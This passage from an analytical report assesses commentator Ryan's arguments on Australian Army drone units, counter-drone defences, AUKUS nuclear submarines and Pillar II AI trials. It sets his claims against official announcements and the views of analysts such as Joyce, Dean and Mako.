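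He also wants the Army to fund concealment, dispersal and stronger protection for the northern bases and supply centres that any Pacific operation would depend on. In June 2025 he called Australian bases "totally defenceless" against drone attacks like Ukraine's and said the government had done nothing about it. Laird (2026), in *Australia's Drone Wake-Up Call*, described them in March as largely undefended, but this is not independent support because Laird was summarising a newspaper article based on the views of Ryan and Michael Shoebridge of Strategic Analysis Australia.

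Ryan's "nothing" is no longer accurate. In December 2025 Defence and its industry partners demonstrated an Australian-designed system for countering small drones, and the Navy, Army and Air Force have received the first of them, according to official documents quoted by Defence Connect. A separate program, Mission Syracuse, covers medium-sized drones and swarms, and *Third Mission Syracuse contract announced* (2026), in Australian Defence Magazine, records another contract in July. In September the government announced A$2.4 billion (US$1.7 billion) for air and missile defence, as Singsit (2026) reported in *Australia announces $1.7bn investment to boost air and missile defence*. These first deliveries and promises of more are not yet enough to protect a network of bases, so Ryan's complaint still largely holds.

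### Does the Army have more drone units than before the war?

In June 2026 Ryan told Martin that the Army had the same number of drone units as before the war in Ukraine. He is right if a drone unit means a whole regiment dedicated to flying drones. The Army has one, the 20th Regiment of the Royal Australian Artillery, which the Department of Defence described in July 2025 as its tactical drone operations unit. The regiment has replaced its Shadow aircraft with the newer Integrator, which gathers intelligence and finds targets.

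The count has changed below the regimental level. The regiment held a parade in June 2025 that marked the re-raising of its 133rd Battery, the Australian Department of Defence reported. It now has three flying batteries, according to the department's *Soldiers test their eyes in the sky* (2025). The 1st Armoured Regiment became a Combat Experimentation Group in 2025, according to EX2's *Defence has awarded $6.2 million to three Australian-based companies*, and now tests new technology for the rest of the Army. Another artillery regiment, the 9th, has received Vector reconnaissance drones and completed three operator courses, Dougherty (2026) reported in *Australian Artillery integrates Vector VTOL drones*. Ryan's sentence is therefore defensible as a count of regiments, but it is misleading about how much has changed.

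Attack drones are the bigger gap, and the Army has begun to fill it. In March 2026 Defence announced that it was expanding a course that teaches soldiers to modify and fly FPV attack drones, according to Army Recognition. In May the 1st Armoured Regiment and New Zealand troops spent two weeks in South Australia with reconnaissance drones, single-use attack drones, FPV drones carrying explosives, a heavy-lift drone for supplies and uncrewed ground vehicles. They linked these through a secure but unclassified radio network. An officer told the Australian Department of Defence that the network let them add commercial equipment very quickly, which is close to the purchasing Ryan asks for.

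The 5th/7th Battalion of the Royal Australian Regiment, an infantry unit, has the most developed plan. The Australian Department of Defence's *Drones set to enhance combat capability* (2026) says that one of its companies has spent the year training drone operators and writing procedures. In 2027 those specialists will move into the other rifle companies, and the battalion hopes to take a combat team with its own strike drones to Talisman Sabre, Australia's large exercise with the United States and other partners. Another brigade, the 7th, is working on defence against drones, and the Army intends to share the results of both.

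This partly meets Ryan's first demand, that drone skills become an ordinary part of soldiering. It does less to meet his second, a permanent drone platoon in each battalion, because it spreads specialists among rifle companies. It is also late, since Talisman Sabre 2027 will come more than five years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the result will be one combat team. Ryan seems right that the Army is slow, but wrong to suggest that it has stood still.

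Ryan's own reporting on the Army has at times been more favourable. In September 2025 he visited the 3rd Brigade near Townsville as the Army's guest and watched it rehearse an assault through obstacles with live ammunition. He wrote for the Lowy Institute that the soldiers had shown they were "up to the task" and credited the 2024 strategy with giving the Army a clear purpose, but he also wrote that the balance of crewed and uncrewed systems had to change. The 3rd is Australia's armoured brigade, which makes it the nearest Australian equivalent of the brigade that lost at Hohenfels seven months later. It had already tried FPV drones and armed uncrewed vehicles at Talisman Sabre that year, the Australian Department of Defence reported, although its main project was preparing for new Redback infantry fighting vehicles. Ryan's two judgements are compatible if he was praising the soldiers and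 criticising how the Army organises and equips them, but each article on its own would give a reader a very different idea of the brigade's chances.

### Joyce on how much autonomy to expect

Keirin Joyce, an Air Force wing commander and former ASPI analyst, shares Ryan's urgency but disagrees with him about some of the technology. In The Strategist's *ADF must master the fight tonight before betting on tomorrow’s autonomy* (April 2026), he warns the ADF against waiting for swarms that fight by themselves. The drones that dominate in Ukraine depend on skilled pilots and on mature, open-source flight software. He wants the ADF to train many more pilots now, using the simulators and competitive leagues that produced the best drone racers.

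Joyce bases his forecast on a map of citations between scientific papers. Research on the controls behind today's FPV drones peaked between 2011 and 2015. Commercial software followed in three or four years, while widespread military use took about a decade. The breakthrough in autonomous drone racing appeared only in 2023. Joyce adds the commercial delay to that date and estimates that reliable autonomy could be ready for large-scale use on a simple battlefield between 2026 and 2028 at the earliest. Using the military delay would give about 2033. He reports that the lead researcher behind the racing work thinks it will more likely take decades, because no battlefield is as predictable as a laboratory.

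A citation map can date this only roughly, because it rests largely on one earlier case and misses engineering that armies and companies keep secret. War may also shorten the delay, since Ukraine has strong reasons to field even a system that works only some of the time. But Joyce's warning does not depend on the exact date. He argues that if the ADF buys immature systems that then fail, disappointment could cut off funding just as the technology becomes good.

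The two men differ most sharply over AI guidance for the last part of a drone's flight. Ryan gives a success rate of 80 per cent, while Joyce is sceptical of claims of 80 to 100 per cent. Joyce thinks many of these systems are improvised, with a small computer imitating a pilot's thumb movements to keep the target in the centre of the picture. They lose their way in cluttered surroundings and are often less accurate than a good pilot. Both men could be partly right if the software helps average pilots a lot but experts very little. Such software would still be useful to an army trying to train many soldiers quickly.

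Ryan and Joyce also disagree about what Australia should make. Ryan wants local factories to produce drones in bulk. Joyce would leave cheap, low-margin hardware to commercial suppliers and focus Australian effort on simulation and training data for AI pilots. Parker's point about magnets is a problem for both plans, because an Australian factory might depend on Chinese parts and a foreign supplier might stop delivering in a war.

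Ryan's plan needs to account for Joyce's point about data. AI pilots will have to learn to fly in fog, in smoke and under forest canopy, and footage from Ukraine's open fields will not teach them much about jungle. Applying Ryan's filters would reveal this problem. If the Army often flew its new drones in northern Australia and Papua New Guinea and kept the recordings, it would train today's pilots and collect the data the next generation of software needs.

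## Ryan on AUKUS submarines and shared technology

The drones Ryan wants would have to compete for money with the nuclear-powered submarines of AUKUS Pillar I, the largest item in the defence program. In his June 2025 article for the Lowy Institute, he wrote that the submarines would arrive "too late to deter" China's military build-up. He also thought the submarines were slowly shrinking the rest of the ADF, because the government was trying to pay for them with a defence budget of only about 2 per cent of GDP. He added that hundreds of AUKUS officials were travelling the world and producing nothing.

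### What Ryan objects to

Ryan had doubts about the submarine plan before the three governments settled its details. In August 2022, in CSIS's *The Task Ahead for Rapid Capability Enhancement in Australian Defense*, he called nuclear submarines and American B-21 bombers "champagne capabilities for a nation with a Jim Beam bourbon budget". He wanted equipment that Defence could field within three to five years, including long-range missiles and swarms of drones.

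He was more positive in March 2023, when the three leaders announced their plan for the submarines. In CSIS's *AUKUS Submarine Agreement*, he praised the submarines' range, lethality and stealth and called the AUKUS partnership critical to deterrence in the Indo-Pacific. He mainly asked what Australia would have to give up. The estimated cost to 2055 was $368 billion, more than seven times that year's defence budget, and Australia still had no modern network to defend against aircraft, missiles and drones. He also doubted that the Navy could find the crews. A Virginia-class boat needs 135 people. The existing Collins-class boats need 58 each, and the Navy had struggled to supply even those.

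A year later, in CSIS's *A New Commander for the ADF*, he urged the incoming chief of the ADF to separate the AUKUS budget from the rest and to argue for more money. He warned that AUKUS could otherwise hollow out the force.

Ryan mainly objects to paying for the submarines out of a budget he already thought too small, and he does not ask the government to cancel them in any of these articles. But more money would not meet all his concerns, because it would do little to make the submarines arrive sooner. In 2023 he also suggested that new underwater sensors and weapons might limit the usefulness of crewed submarines from the 2040s, when the first Australian-built boat is due. If he is right, the later part of the program looks doubtful however the government funds it. In *Issues in Australia's Defence Strategy*, Ryan says he asked in one of his ABC articles whether the submarines are right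 for a country of Australia's size and means.

### Are the submarines starving the rest of the force?

Ryan's premise about spending still holds on the measure the government used before it adopted NATO's. In 2023 he expected the submarines to take around 20 per cent of the defence budget for three to four decades. The 2026 plan gives them 17 to 23 per cent of the investment program, but only 8 to 11 per cent of all defence funding, which also covers costs such as wages. His figure is about right for investment but roughly double the planned share of the whole budget.

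Before the 2026 strategy came out, Ryan wrote in *Australia’s new National Defence Strategy must embrace adaptation as warfare evolves* that the submarines were taking a larger proportion of the "defence pie". In CSIS's *Australia’s New National Defence Strategy*, he had put their share in the 2024 plan at 17 per cent, more than land forces (16 per cent) or air forces (14 per cent). The range in the 2026 plan starts at the same 17 per cent, so the official plans are consistent with his claim but do not prove it.

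Funding for the rest of the program has also grown on paper. Without the submarines, which take 17 per cent of the 2024 program, that program leaves about $274 billion, while the 2026 program leaves between $329 billion and $354 billion. These figures are not adjusted for inflation and cover slightly different decades, and most of the growth in the 2026 plan comes after 2030. The submarines could therefore be reducing funding for other forces now, even if the plan leaves more for them later.

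Ryan offers little evidence that they are doing so. In 2024 he noted that the Navy was laying up ships and the Army was closing combat units, but he blamed a shortage of people for both. Levick (2026), in *I’m a defence reporter. This is what we’ve already lost*, supports him more directly, arguing that the wider force is already bearing the opportunity costs of AUKUS. Levick also notes that nuclear submarines cannot shoot down drones or clear sea mines, which Iran used to close the Strait of Hormuz.

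### The case for the submarines

A conventional submarine has to come near the surface regularly to run its diesel engines and recharge its batteries, where aircraft and radar can find it. A nuclear-powered submarine does not have to do this, and it can cross an ocean quickly while submerged and stay on patrol until the crew runs short of food. In *AUKUS at the watershed*, mablong argues that this matters to Australia because of its geography. Australia's sea approaches span two oceans, and it wants to be able to threaten an adversary's forces north of the equator for months at a time.

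Cheap drones cannot yet do this. Small underwater vehicles run on batteries, so they are slower, carry less and need to recharge, and they are hard to contact once they dive. Ukraine's sea drones have done well in the Black Sea, but the distances there are short. Ryan's method for adapting Ukraine's lessons to the Pacific starts with distance, which favours the submarines here. Jennifer Parker, in *Does AUKUS Pillar I provide capability bang for buck*, accepts that opportunity cost is the right question but denies that cheaper alternatives could do the same job.

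Supporters also expect the submarines to make a stronger adversary more cautious. The Lowy Institute's *Deterring at a distance* argues that they would help Australia counter a naval blockade or an attack from long range. The institute's *Deterrence alliance power* calls them the "apex predators of the sea" and predicts that they will be even more formidable when they work with uncrewed vessels and outside sensors. This combination is close to the mix of crewed and uncrewed systems Ryan wants.

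The case is weaker on timing. The allied submarines due to rotate through Western Australia would strengthen deterrence earlier, but their own governments will command them. In May 2026 the partners agreed that Australia would seek three Virginia class boats already in American service instead of a mix of new and used ones, according to Shephard Media's *AUKUS advance on UUVs contrasts with Virginia-class compromise*. Used boats have fewer years left, so any delay to the Australian-built ones would matter more.

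Whether the submarines come too late depends on when the danger is greatest. In 2023 Ryan cited analysts who thought the riskiest period would end with the decade, but he has also written of a long "cold but connected" competition with China. If the rivalry lasts for decades, submarines that arrive in the 2030s will still be useful. Ryan's argument is a good reason to buy missiles and drones now, but a weaker reason not to buy the submarines.

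### Ryan's few remarks on Pillar II

Ryan seems to have said very little about Pillar II by name, although its work on AI and autonomy is close to his main interests. His clearest mention is in CSIS's *A New Defense Review for Australia* (April 2023), where he counted the DSR's support for "collaboration on advanced technologies under AUKUS Pillar 2" as part of the mainly good news about new technology. He did not assess the program.

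In August 2022, Ryan proposed a joint AUKUS version of DARPA, the American agency that funds high-risk military research, but he did not mention Pillar II. His 2025 complaint about AUKUS officials did not distinguish between the pillars. When he discussed technology and alliances with Hammond-Errey in *Chaos and Interregnum* in early 2026, AUKUS did not come up. The criticisms of Pillar II below therefore come from other people, but Ryan's general demands for speed and mass are a useful standard for judging it.

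### What the AI trials did

The United Kingdom hosted the first AUKUS technology demonstration in 2023, using a swarm of uncrewed "AI-enabled assets", according to CSIS's *AUKUS Pillar Two*. The UK Ministry of Defence reported that the partners retrained AI models while the aircraft were in flight and exchanged models with one another, both of which it called world firsts.

A model trained on example images to recognise vehicles may miss them if the enemy changes their camouflage. Engineers would normally collect new images, retrain the model and load it after the drone lands. Retraining it in flight lets the drone use the updated model during the same mission. If the software is compatible, exchanging models also lets one country's drone use what another country's model has learned. Retraining in flight and exchanging models are the closest AUKUS comes to the fast, shared adaptation Ryan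 admires in Ukraine.

Later trials tested the technology in more realistic settings. In October 2024, operators in Australia controlled autonomous systems off the American coast, and operators in the United States controlled others near Jervis Bay, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*. At Talisman Sabre in July 2025, an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft carried jointly developed AI for finding submarines. The AI analysed signals from the three countries' sonobuoys, floating listening devices that aircraft drop into the sea. The department reports that the AI helped the forces find and identify submarines faster than human operators could alone, but does not give the time saved or the rate of false alarms.

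That trial is also relevant to Ryan's doubts about crewed submarines. If AI helps the AUKUS partners find Chinese submarines, similar software could help China find Australian ones. But faster analysis does not enable a sonobuoy to pick up sound from farther away, so the trial is only weak evidence that the ocean is becoming transparent.

### Export controls and lack of focus

The partners need legal permission to share much of this technology. American arms-export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, have been a major obstacle, and all three countries have been changing their laws. In *AUKUS Pillar 2* (2024), from BENS, an American business group concerned with national security, Adam Leslie said reform was moving very fast by government standards, but that the partners kept finding new barriers as they removed old ones. In May 2026 the three defence ministers were still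 promising to exempt more trade from licensing, according to the Australian Naval Institute's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defence Ministers’ Meeting*.

Dean and Nason (2025) pointed out in *AUKUS Pillar II Is Failing in Its Mission* that easier trade does not by itself deliver equipment. Peter Dean had helped run the secretariat for Australia's 2023 review. The two called Pillar II "a solution in search of a problem". It had begun in 2021 with four areas of technology and grown to eight a year later, with little money of its own. Australia had created an agency of more than 550 people for the submarines, but Pillar II had no comparable organisation. This complicates Ryan's complaint about AUKUS officials, because Pillar II may have had too few people dedicated to it.

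ASPI's *If AUKUS Pillar Two isn’t focused* (2025) reported that Abraham Denmark, who helped set up AUKUS in the Biden administration, and Charles Edel also found the priorities "too broad and unfocused". None of these critics wanted to abandon Pillar II. Dean and Nason proposed a shared fund and one to three leading projects, based on technology nearly ready for service. ASPI's *AUKUS Pillar Two can deliver fast* argued that Pillar II could still produce results quickly if the governments repaired it, starting with visible budgets so that companies would know when and how to invest.

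### The undersea project

The partners have since taken part of this advice. On 30 May 2026 they announced their first "signature project", which will develop payloads, such as sensors or weapons, and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles. The UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) confirms that deliveries are due to start in 2027. Each country will first develop a different type of payload, designed to also fit the others' vehicles, and the three will then develop more together. They will also work on common standards and control systems.

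The fact sheet does not mention AI. The description of the payloads as "AI-enabled" comes from Gerald Mako's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. The description is plausible because undersea vehicles need a good deal of autonomy, but the partners may not use AI in every payload.

The project is fairly fast measured from its announcement, as the first deliveries could come within about a year and a half. Measured from the launch of AUKUS in 2021, they will have taken six years, longer than the three to five Ryan asked for in 2022. Pillar II was supposed to bring early results while Australia waited for submarines, but its first signature project is due to deliver in the same year that allied submarines may start their rotations.

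It is harder to judge on mass. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore* (2026), Richard Marles said the three countries were putting in "real money", but the fact sheet gives neither a budget nor quantities. Interchangeable payloads could help, because a manufacturer could sell one design to three navies. Strategic Analysis Australia's *At sea amid ships, cables & drones* points out that the partners also avoid the delay of designing a common vehicle. But payloads add little mass if there are few vehicles to carry them, and in 2024 Ryan complained that Australia was buying very few uncrewed submersibles.

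A proposal in the United States Studies Centre's *A menu of AI and autonomy options for AUKUS Pillar II* would suit Ryan better. It calls for an AUKUS version of Replicator, an American program for fielding large numbers of autonomous systems cheap enough to lose.

### The risk of escalation

Mako supports the undersea project but worries that autonomous vehicles could turn an incident into a crisis. In disputed waters, a vehicle might misread a signal and act on it, and another country's vehicle might respond before anyone could intervene. Investigators might struggle to establish whether the first act was deliberate, accidental or caused by a software error. He does not cite a case of this happening. The risk is greater for armed vehicles than for those that only carry sensors, and the fact sheet lists strike among the planned uses.

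He also worries about software updates. The three countries test and certify autonomous software differently, and engineers may change an AI component faster than anyone can check it. The partners may not share all their data either, so two vehicles could behave differently in the same situation. These concerns directly challenge Ryan, who holds up Ukrainian drone units, which often update their software daily, as an example. Daily updates make sense for a country already at war, but in peacetime a faulty update could help start a war.

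Mako wants the partners to agree on when undersea systems may act without direct human oversight, and to set up fast channels for communicating after an incident. He also wants the ADF to define when a person must intervene, and to test its vehicles with poor communications and ambiguous contacts.

Ryan would probably accept much of this. He told Hammond-Errey that AI can offer options but that "humans must make the decision" on large questions of strategy and policy. That principle is hard to apply to undersea vehicles, because a commander may be unable to contact one when it meets something unexpected. The commander then has to decide before launch, by setting limits on where the vehicle may go and what it may attack.
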